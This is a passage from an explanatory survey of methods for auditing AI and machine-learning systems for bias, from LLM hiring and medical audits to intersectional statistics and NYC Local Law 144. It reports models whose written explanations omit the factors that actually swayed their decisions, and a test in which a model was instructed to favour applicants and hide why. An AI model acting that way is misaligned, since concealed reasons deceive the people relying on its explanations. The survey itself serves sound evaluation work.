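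When the researchers corrected only for the tests within each model and outcome, six differences remained. All six favoured Black patients and appeared with prompts that stated the patient's race. The largest difference in opioid offers came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital that switched models could drastically change its patients' treatment without creating any gap between groups.

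A pilot for the study shows how easily a test can miss a bias. The original cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. This would have hidden any racial bias in how those models rate pain, so the researchers removed the patient's rating.

Some recent medical audits are less reassuring. The paper cites an emergency triage audit in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. As with any flip rate, some of those changes may reflect general instability. Another triage audit, which used patients' actual outcomes, found that models wrongly changed priorities in response to homelessness and psychiatric history but not race.

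### Open-ended answers

People use chatbots more often to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of use in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025). They replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different stored user names and had GPT-4o compare the answers. Across 100,000 conversations, they found no significant difference in quality by gender or race for GPT-4o mini.

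They also measured how often a pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user was named Ashley, but about 5% of the time when the user was named Anthony. If we draw one answer for each name at random, the chance that Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering is about $0.5 \times 0.95 = 47.5\%$. The chance of the reverse is about $0.5 \times 0.05 = 2.5\%$. They subtract the second from the first, which gives 45%. If the name had no effect, the two chances would be equal and the result would be zero, however random the answers were.

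Most requests aren't ambiguous in this way. Averaged over tasks, GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful gender stereotypes was a small fraction of 1%. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, and GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of the six models.

The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's judgements matched people's less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White users, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White users. The method also can't detect bias against the way people write, because it changes only the name and keeps the message the same.

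Differences in tone are harder to establish. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B for career advice on behalf of eight kinds of people, who differed in age, gender and immigrant status. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (p = 0.012).

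This is weak evidence of bias. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of two models, which makes 224 tests, and reported the largest differences without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 11 p-values below 0.05. They collected only one answer per prompt. The paper describes its hedging figures as rates per 100 words, but every average is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that the figures are average counts per answer across 30 answers. If so, the main finding is a difference between 22 hedging words and 12. The researchers call the results exploratory.

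### Is a reversed gap overcorrection or noise?

Many researchers suspect that the preference for women and minorities comes from overcorrection. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that training against racism and sexism might have overshot, or that the people who rated the model's answers might have had unusual preferences. Törnberg's results fit the first explanation. Developers have a strong reason to fix a model that prefers applicants named Emily to those named Lakisha, because anyone can test for that bias. The penalty for dialect, which is harder to spot, remained.

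The consistent direction also supports this reading. Random instability would not make models from so many companies lean the same way, or make the one model that favoured White names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also the only one that significantly favoured men. But the evidence is indirect, because both that study and Törnberg's tested finished models. A better test would run the same audit on a model before and after the later training. Eloundou and colleagues found that this training greatly reduced harmful stereotypes in open-ended answers, but that doesn't show it reversed any preferences in hiring.

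The other interpretation is that the reversed gaps are too small or unstable to matter. Most of the gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* were under 2 points, GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or gender, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap that remained significant after statistical correction. Karvonen and Marks measured larger gaps, but these appeared or disappeared depending on details of the prompt.

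A small gap can still affect many people. If a million people apply through systems that use the same model, half with each kind of name, a 1-percentage-point gap in callback rates means 5,000 fewer callbacks for one group. Human employers' biases vary and partly offset one another, as the gender gaps in Kline and colleagues' experiment did, but one widely used model would repeat the same preference everywhere. An unstable gap can also do harm, because an employer can't know in advance whether a particular prompt will produce it.

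A model may also show no gap simply because it is bad at the task. *Fairness Is Not Enough* audited eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant work experience from irrelevant. A system that gives nearly everyone the same score will pass a paired test but is useless for choosing whom to hire.

Overcorrection seems the better explanation for the models that Karvonen and Marks tested, because gaps of around 10 points in a consistent direction are hard to dismiss as noise. For the newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, any preference appears to be small in simple hiring prompts, but Karvonen and Marks's models also looked fair until the prompts became realistic. Until someone tests the newer models with the same company descriptions and strict hiring standards, we can't tell whether developers have fixed the problem or the simpler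 prompts don't reveal it.

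## Finding kinds of bias that nobody listed in advance

A paired test can only reveal a reaction to something its author thought to change. The lender in the loan example changed names. If the model also penalised applicants for casual writing or grammatical mistakes, both copies of an application would contain them. The model would refuse both, and the pair would count as equal treatment. Testing more names or more applications would not reveal this. The lender needs a longer list of things to change, which people can write or software can propose.

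### A longer list

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) extended the list by hand for call centres. Some call centres use language models to read transcripts and answer questions about the employee who took the call, such as whether they greeted the customer. The answers can affect the employee's pay and promotion.

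The researchers chose 13 attributes. Four concern the employee's identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability), five concern context (such as past scores and job title), and four concern style (directness, politeness, formality and expressed empathy). They edited 3,000 real transcripts and gave them to 18 models. These are some of the average flip rates:

| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
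| Coaching notes from earlier reviews | 16.4% |
| Ethnicity, signalled by name and wording | 9.7% |
| Type of customer | 9.6% |
| Religion, signalled by name and wording | 9.2% |
| Past scores | 9.0% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Religion, signalled by name only | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity, signalled by name only | 6.0% |

An audit limited to names would have missed the largest effect. Coaching notes describe earlier calls, so they should not change the judgement of the current call.

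Averaged over all attributes, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these flips are noise, since repeating an identical prompt changed 1.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's answers and 9.0% of DeepSeek-R1's, whose overall flip rate was 10.9%. The researchers treat the excess over this noise as unfairness, but they did not compare the edits with neutral paraphrases. Inserting coaching notes changes more text than swapping a name, which may explain part of the difference in their flip rates. The flip rates also don't show which employees lose out.

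Adding fairness instructions to the prompt lowered the flip rate by 1.3 to 4.2 points for seven of the eight models tested this way and raised it slightly for the other. The researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. It leaves out age and grammatical mistakes, for example.

### Having a language model propose the factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the list. Their pipeline needs only a set of typical inputs and the tested model's answers. They ran it on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. It works as follows:

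1. Software sorts the inputs into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 inputs and lists factors that might sway a biased person. For each factor, it writes one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it. It never sees the tested model's answers.
3. Another model follows the instructions to write two versions of each input. A third model checks a sample of the pairs, and the pipeline drops the factor if more than a quarter of them differ in other important ways.
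4. The tested model decides on the original inputs and explains its reasoning. The pipeline drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its explanations.
5. The tested model decides on both versions of 200 inputs, and the pipeline applies McNemar's test to the results. It then repeats the test on larger samples, for four to six rounds in total.
6. During these rounds, the pipeline drops factors that the model often cites when its decision flips, and factors that have almost no chance of becoming significant.

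The pipeline uses Bonferroni's correction, so with 50 factors the threshold for each is 0.001. Checking the results after every round creates further chances for a false alarm, so the threshold is much stricter in early rounds. When the pipeline has used a share $t$ of the inputs, the threshold is

$$\alpha_t = 2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is the cut-off that matches the final threshold, 3.29 in this example. Halfway through the inputs, the threshold is about 0.000003. The lender's 100 changed decisions, split 60 to 40, would not come close to meeting it. With 50 factors, the split must be at least 74 to 26 at that point, and 67 to 33 once the pipeline has used all the inputs.

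Stopping early saved about a third of the computing cost. All the experiments together cost about $5,000 in fees for using the models.

### What the pipeline found

The pipeline tested each reported factor on 766 to 2,500 inputs and found 52 significant effects that the models rarely mentioned. The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0, and most of those in hiring were between 3 and 5. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities, as in many recent audits that used hand-written lists.

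The total of 52 overstates the variety. The pipeline often reported one preference several times because o3 had proposed several ways to signal it, such as changing a first name or a pronoun. Four of Claude Sonnet 4's six effects in hiring were versions of a preference for women. In all, 46 of the 52 effects concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which most auditors would have listed anyway. The other six came from three less obvious factors:

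| Factor | Task | Increase in approvals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B: 4.0 |
| Flawless English instead of frequent errors | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.8; Gemma 3 12B: 3.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 |
| Formal instead of casual writing | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.4; Gemma 3 12B: 3.3 |

The software engineering job in the hiring test did not require Spanish. The models might favor any second language, or they might associate Spanish with an ethnic group. To find out, the researchers added fluency in one of four languages to 200 CVs and tested four models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German never raised them by more than 2.0. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but the evidence is weak because none of these effects was significant after correction and the test did not include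 QwQ-32B, the model in which the pipeline had found the preference.

### Biases missing from the stated reasons

In the loan task, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

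Another pair of loan applications described a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model refused the loan when the janitor was listed as Caucasian, citing a suspiciously high income and possible fraud. It approved the loan when the janitor was listed as African American, citing "a strong income level" for the same figure. The decisions in any one pair could differ by chance, but across 1,490 pairs the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for the minority version. The model cited ethnicity in under 2% of responses.

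Someone who read only the explanations would have found the reasons plausible and missed the pattern. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously help. The researchers found three unmentioned biases in QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, and three in an ordinary model built from the same base.

But the pipeline can exclude evidence of serious unfairness because it drops factors that often appear in a model's explanations. In one hiring test, flawless English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects. The pipeline excluded this result because language skills appeared in 79% of the model's explanations. It would also exclude a preference for one race if the explanations openly cited race. Dropping these factors helps find biases that a reader of the explanations would miss, but an auditor looking for unfair treatment should keep the results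 for both cited and uncited factors.

A finding of no bias can be misleading. The pipeline reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, largely because Grok had cited 87% of the candidate factors in its explanations of the original applications, so the pipeline never tested them. In one case, Grok inferred from a student's name that she probably belonged to an under-represented minority, and counted this in her favour. The software that checks the explanations can also mistake a mention of a factor for a reason behind the decision, and Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant to the loan. In a check of 100 explanations, the software's judgments matched those of human readers 84% of the time.

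### How far to trust the results

Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, but the reported intervals are too wide. They come from a formula intended for two separate groups of people, although each applicant in the data appears in both versions. For the religion effect, the reported interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points barely excludes zero, yet the paired test gives a p-value below one in a million. An interval that matches this p-value would run from roughly 2.2 to 5.2 points. The 17 effects whose intervals include zero also passed the strict paired test, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of them.

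A more serious concern is that the edits may change more than the intended factor. The quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for this reason, including age in hiring. To make applicants look older, the editing model added jobs going back twenty years, which also gave them more experience. The absence of age from the hiring results is therefore not evidence that age does not affect the models' decisions.

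Some flawed edits passed the check. In the researchers' example of casual and formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed" vacation with the family. Gemma 3 27B refused the casual applicant and approved the formal one, but it may have been responding to the mention of family rather than the style.

The pipeline also misses real effects. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points, but the average effect it reported was only 3.4 points, so many effects of that size must go unnoticed. The researchers describe their estimates as lower bounds, but selection may have inflated them, because a modest effect is more likely to pass a strict threshold when chance has exaggerated it.

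A follow-up test on Gemma 3 12B supports the first of these concerns. The researchers chose four factors that the pipeline had flagged in hiring and five it had not, and generated new edits for each factor three times. The direction of each effect stayed the same. But the five unflagged factors, which included willingness to relocate, changed interview rates by 2.0 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the four flagged factors.

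### Blind spots in the search

The pipeline can't find a bias that o3 doesn't propose. In the prompt, o3 was instructed to pay special attention to protected attributes, so its suggestions of gender and race are unsurprising. It was also instructed to propose factors that apply to many inputs, which made it less likely to propose one that matters only to a few applicants. And because it reads only 30 inputs, it may never see an unusual feature.

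The researchers tested the pipeline by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 biases and always identified the right direction. However, the researchers had based these biases on factors the pipeline had already proposed, so the test shows that the pipeline can confirm a strong bias on its list, but not how often the list leaves one out.

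Repeating the search can catch some biases that a single run misses. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found a gender bias every time, preferences for good English and formal writing four times, and a preference for minority ethnicities twice. No two runs contradicted each other. An auditor could also use a different model to propose factors in some of the runs. The pipeline accepts factors written by people too, so the auditor could add suggestions from loan officers and rejected applicants.

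Another remedy is to give the model that proposes biases examples of the tested model's mistakes. *BiasScope* (2026) does this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. It starts with known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and alters answers to trigger them. A "teacher" model analyzes the judge's decisions and explanations and proposes further biases. The method then tests these proposals on separate data, adds the confirmed ones to its list and repeats. This can reveal biases that nobody would guess from the inputs alone, but the search may stay close to the biases it started with.

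Both methods look for factors that change a decision. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) looks instead for biased wording in the texts that models write. It extracts recurring patterns of words from the texts themselves rather than starting with a list of offensive terms or stereotypes. The aim is to detect subtler problems such as condescension, which a model can express without using any word on such a list.

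### A preference is not always unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in a descriptive sense, to mean any systematic change in decisions caused by a feature of the input. A bias in the normative sense is also unfair. Their pipeline detects only descriptive bias, and they say that users must judge whether each result is a problem.

The pipeline sometimes flags a factor that is clearly reasonable to use. In a test adapted from an earlier study of demographic bias, it checked 281 factors on Gemma 2 9B and flagged only the size of the loan relative to the applicant's income. The model favoured people who asked for smaller loans relative to their income, as a careful lender would. The pipeline flagged this because the model hadn't given it as a reason.

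The call-centre audit rests on the assumption that none of its 13 attributes should affect the model's answer. That is reasonable for an employee's religion, but less so for expressed empathy. One edit replaces "I see" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". If the question is whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern, the two versions may deserve different answers, in which case a flip would not be a fault.

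The preference for flawless English in loan applications is harder to judge. A lender could check whether applicants who make grammatical mistakes default more often when their finances are otherwise the same. If they don't, the model is turning away good customers for no reason. If they do, the lender still has to decide whether to use a signal that would disadvantage immigrants and people with dyslexia most.

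## Testing small groups and combinations of groups

A tester can list every relevant attribute and still miss a bias against people with a particular combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that approves only Black men and White women. With 100 applicants of each kind, the approvals are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
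|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, although it refuses every Black woman and every White man. A paired test could miss this too. Changing the applicant's race flips every decision, but half the flips favour Black applicants and half favour White applicants, so the net gap is zero.

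Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. It can happen unintentionally. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, even algorithms designed to make models fair often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

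### Searching every combination

The obvious remedy is to check the combinations as well. Kearns and colleagues require that, for every group $g$ in a chosen collection,

$$P(g)\,\left|P(\hat{Y}=1)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid g)\right|\le\gamma$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. Black women in the example score $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$.

Multiplying the gap by the group's share keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating, but it also gives a low score to severe treatment of those groups. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 0.5% of them. That group's score is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025, the same score a group containing half of all applicants would get from a gap of half a percentage point.

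The groups tested must be ones that a fairly simple rule can describe, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misjudged. Even so, there may be too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the most unfairly treated group is computationally hard in the worst case. They also showed that the search is equivalent to a familiar machine-learning task, which amounts to predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a simple predictor does better than chance, its rule describes a group that the model treats differently. Ordinary learning algorithms often handle this task well in practice, and the researchers used one to audit models on a data set with 18 protected attributes.

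*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact optimiser instead. It can take much longer, but if it finishes, it has certainly found the worst group in the data. It also describes that group as a plain combination of traits, such as White women over 60, whereas the linear rules that Kearns and colleagues used can mix parts of several groups.

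### How many cases a small group needs

The worst group in a data set may only have been unlucky. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% for one group and 15% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs this many cases from each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{(0.15-0.10)^2}\approx 680$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the second group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a random sample has to include about $680/0.005 = 136{,}000$ people to contain 680 of its members. If the tester instead compares the group with everyone else, about 400 members are enough, because the error rate of such a large comparison group is almost exactly known. That still requires a random sample of 80,000. Metrics that use only some of the cases need larger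 samples. Equal opportunity, for example, counts only people who would repay, so if half the group would repay, the sample must be twice as large.

Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. Five races, two sexes, four age bands and disability status produce $5 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 80$ cells. A sample of 10,000 applicants averages 125 per cell, and the rarest cells may be empty. If the tester also includes broader groups, such as disabled women of any age or race, there are 269 groups to check.

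Testing all 80 cells also calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction raises the number of cases needed per group from 680 to about 1,580.

### Matching the test to the group's size

Many audits flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a significance test suited to the amount of data. If the group and the rest of the population each have at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals, the method uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every possible refusal rate as equally likely and updates on the data.

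Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants but 8 of the 10 from a small group. The Bayesian calculation gives a 3.3% chance that the group's true refusal rate is below 50%. The cut-off is 2.5%, so the test doesn't report a disparity. If the lender refuses 9 of the 10, the chance falls to 0.6% and the test does report one.

Ferrara and colleagues tried this on two standard data sets, one about criminal defendants and one about incomes, repeating each audit on 20 random splits of the data. For one small group of defendants, a 10-point threshold flagged a violation in about half the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence to conclude there was one. For a large group in the income data, the threshold missed a smaller gap that the test found significant.

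Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If the lender refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can show that it is worse off. With 20 members, a lender that treated the group like everyone else would refuse all of them 12% of the time.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point where the uncertainty about a gap exceeds the gap itself. It proposes a score called significant excess, the part of a gap that sampling error can't plausibly explain. If a group's approval rate is 12 points below everyone else's, with a 95% interval of 3 to 21 points, the excess is 3 points. If the gap is 20 points but the interval runs from −5 to 45, the excess is zero.

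The researchers also used this idea to train models. Many fairness methods penalise a model for every gap in its training data, including gaps that are only noise. The new method mainly penalises gaps with strong statistical support. In a German credit data set with 500 training cases and 32 groups, almost no gap was significant, and the method left the model's predictions about as good as before. When the researchers removed the significance check and kept the penalty equally strong, the model's log loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance.

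But a zero score doesn't show that a group is treated fairly. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, and that the method then does little to correct it. Its summary score is also an average over groups. If one of 80 groups had an excess of 8 points and the others had none, the average would be 0.1. Testers should therefore report the interval for each group and list the groups that are too small to judge.

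### Getting more evidence about sparse groups

Testers can get a steadier estimate for a small group by pooling its data with data from related groups. Suppose a model misjudges 5 of 20 older disabled women, an error rate of 25%, and its error rate for similar groups is 10%. A tester who gives the similar groups the weight of 40 cases would estimate $(5+4)/(20+40) = 15\%$. The result depends heavily on the chosen weight. Němeček and colleagues note that one fairness measure with similar smoothing for small groups becomes uninformative when there are many attributes, because the smoothing setting determines its value.

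Pooling can also hide the bias the tester is looking for. In the gerrymandering example, the approval rates for Black people and for women are both 50%. An estimate for Black women based on those two rates would also be 50%, but their true rate is zero.

Targeted collection provides real evidence instead. The tester recruits 680 members of the group directly rather than drawing a random sample of 136,000 people. This requires knowing who belongs to the group, and the recruits may not be typical. For example, people who volunteer through a disability charity may have had more help with their application forms. The tester must also weight the group back down to its 0.5% share when calculating the model's overall error rate.

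Testers can also write the cases themselves. If they write 50 loan applications and produce a version of each for all 80 combinations, they need only 4,000 runs, and the rarest combination gets as many cases as the most common. This shows how the model reacts to the cues, but it can't measure error rates, because invented applicants never repay or default. Software that generates synthetic records has another weakness, because it learns about a rare group from the same few real cases.

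### Finding groups that nobody recorded

The methods so far require a record of who belongs to which group. Medical images often lack one, and the patients a model fails may not share any recorded attribute. The 2019 work on hidden stratification drew attention to this problem. Slice discovery addresses it by searching for groups of similar cases that a model gets wrong:

1. A neural network turns each case into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar cases get similar vectors.
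2. An algorithm forms clusters of cases that have similar content and on which the model makes similar mistakes.
3. Software or a person describes what the cases in each cluster have in common.
4. The tester measures the model's error rate on fresh cases that fit the description.

The last step is essential. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases whatever their content, and an algorithm sorts 2,000 cases into 40 clusters of 50. There is a 63% chance that at least one cluster will have an error rate of 20% or more. An algorithm that uses the errors to form the clusters will produce even larger gaps. On fresh cases, the error rate in any of these clusters would fall back to about 10%.

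Domino, an influential method from 2022, represents images with CLIP, a model that gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. It can therefore describe a cluster by looking for text whose vector is close to those of the images. It forms clusters by scoring how well each case fits a slice $S$:

$$P(u\mid S)\,\big[P(y\mid S)\,P(\hat{y}\mid S)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here $u$ is the case's vector, $y$ the true label and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to shared mistakes and less to shared content.

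Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and image metadata as well as the images. They tested it on chest X-ray classifiers with three kinds of planted failure:

- **Misleading link:** in training, tubes and other devices appeared mostly in images without a collapsed lung.
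- **Rare view:** only 2% of the training images of enlarged hearts were taken from the side.
- **Wrong labels:** the researchers flipped 30% of the labels on abnormal images taken from the front.

They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical cases in a slice that belong to the group with the planted failure. The baseline is the share of all misclassified cases that have the relevant attribute. These are some of the results:

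| Information used | Misleading link | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Baseline without slices | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did best on the rare view because it records the view directly. With wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations of information the researchers tried beat the baseline. Even these figures are optimistic. For each run, the researchers reported the best of up to five slices. A real auditor could not pick out the best one without already knowing the answer. The researchers also made sure that 20% of the test images came from the failing group.

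The descriptions need interpretation too. The most distinctive word for the wrong labels was "portable". Connecting it to the planted failure requires knowing, as radiologists would, that portable machines take X-rays from the front.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to get more reliable descriptions from the model itself. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict features people can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then base their answers on those features. CB-SLICE finds the features that most influence the model's wrong answers and clusters the misclassified cases by those features. On four image data sets with known weak groups, its precision at 10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models.

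In one data set, the model classified pictures as men or women. CB-SLICE described one slice of misclassified men as having blond hair and no big nose, a combination found in about 1.5% of the pictures of men and 22% of the pictures of women. For a slice of misclassified women, Domino's explanation included the word "man", which would not help fix the model. But CB-SLICE needs people to label the features first, so it can't identify a cause they left out. It also clusters only mistakes, so a tester has to count the model's correct answers on similar cases to tell whether the error rate is unusually high.

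A person can also guide the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm that selects cases for an annotator to label as inside or outside a suspected slice. The algorithm learned fastest when it selected the cases it classified with the least certainty. The researchers used online comments with existing labels, such as whether a comment mentioned women or had drawn the reaction "disagree". With 250 of the 12,504 available labels, the best version identified the "disagree" comments with 85.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common such comments are. If 80% of comments fell outside the slice, an algorithm that put none in it would be 80% accurate. People had also defined the slices beforehand, so the experiment suggests that testers can identify the members of a suspected slice with few labels, but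 it doesn't show that the method can discover a new slice.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* makes some testing of combinations compulsory. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

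$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The city's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants. The impact ratio for women is 0.979, which suggests almost equal treatment, but some combinations do worse:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
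|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The law sets no minimum ratio, but the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In this example, only Native American women fall below 0.8. Chance could easily explain their result, and selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule does not flag the gap between Black and White men, which is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.014), although that gap would not be statistically significant after correcting for all 13 comparisons with White men.

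Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, that is any category with fewer than 52 people, so auditors could omit Native American men, Native American women, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. They could also omit Native Americans as a whole, who number 41. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the published summary must still give the omitted category's figures and the reason for leaving it out.

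A percentage is a poor cut-off, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of a million applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 19,000, which is more than enough for a precise estimate, but in an audit of 500, the auditor would have to calculate a ratio for a group of 10.

The required calculations also leave out age and disability. An auditor may combine data from several employers, so opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

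Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agency responsible has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026, the agency had more money and staff and was paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale's *Don’t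 Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

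## Searching for rare and adversarial failing cases

In the tests described so far, the tester usually decides what to run before seeing any results. That works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a lender's model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently in one application out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random applications has only about a 10% chance of including even one of them. A directed search uses the result of each case to choose the next. Its aim is to find failures, so it doesn't try to keep the cases typical. Most searches follow the same loop:

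1. Propose a case.
2. Run the model on it, often alongside a copy that differs only in the protected attribute.
3. Score how badly the model fails, or how close it comes to failing.
4. Alter the case in a way that should raise the score.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The score that guides the search should change gradually, so that the tester can tell when a case is getting closer to failing. Suppose a credit model gives applicants up to 100 points, approves those with at least 50, and takes 4 points off for women. It gives a man 70 points and a woman with the same record 66, so it approves both. The tester lowers the income on both records until the scores are 61 and 57, then 52 and 48, and the model now refuses only the woman. The decisions alone would have shown no progress until the last step.

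### Searching tables of data

Early fairness searches worked on classifiers that score people from tables of data. Themis, from *Fairness Testing* by Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), fills in each field at random, changes the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. It repeats this until it can estimate how often the decision changes with a chosen precision. One of the 20 classifiers it tested, a decision tree designed to avoid gender bias, gave men and women favourable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing a person's gender changed the prediction in 11.27% of cases.

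Random search wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool that starts at random and then searches around each failure it finds. It changes a field other than the protected attribute by one step, for example by slightly raising the number of working hours, and tests the new pair. This works because most models respond smoothly to small changes, so cases similar to a failing one often fail too. The most advanced version also learns which fields and directions of change keep producing failures. On six classifiers that predicted income, the share of generated cases that failed was on average 9.6 times as high as with random testing.

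*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) worked out which inputs would send a simplified copy of the model down a different path. Without the directed part of the search, the average success rate on four data sets fell from 43.9% to 25.2%.

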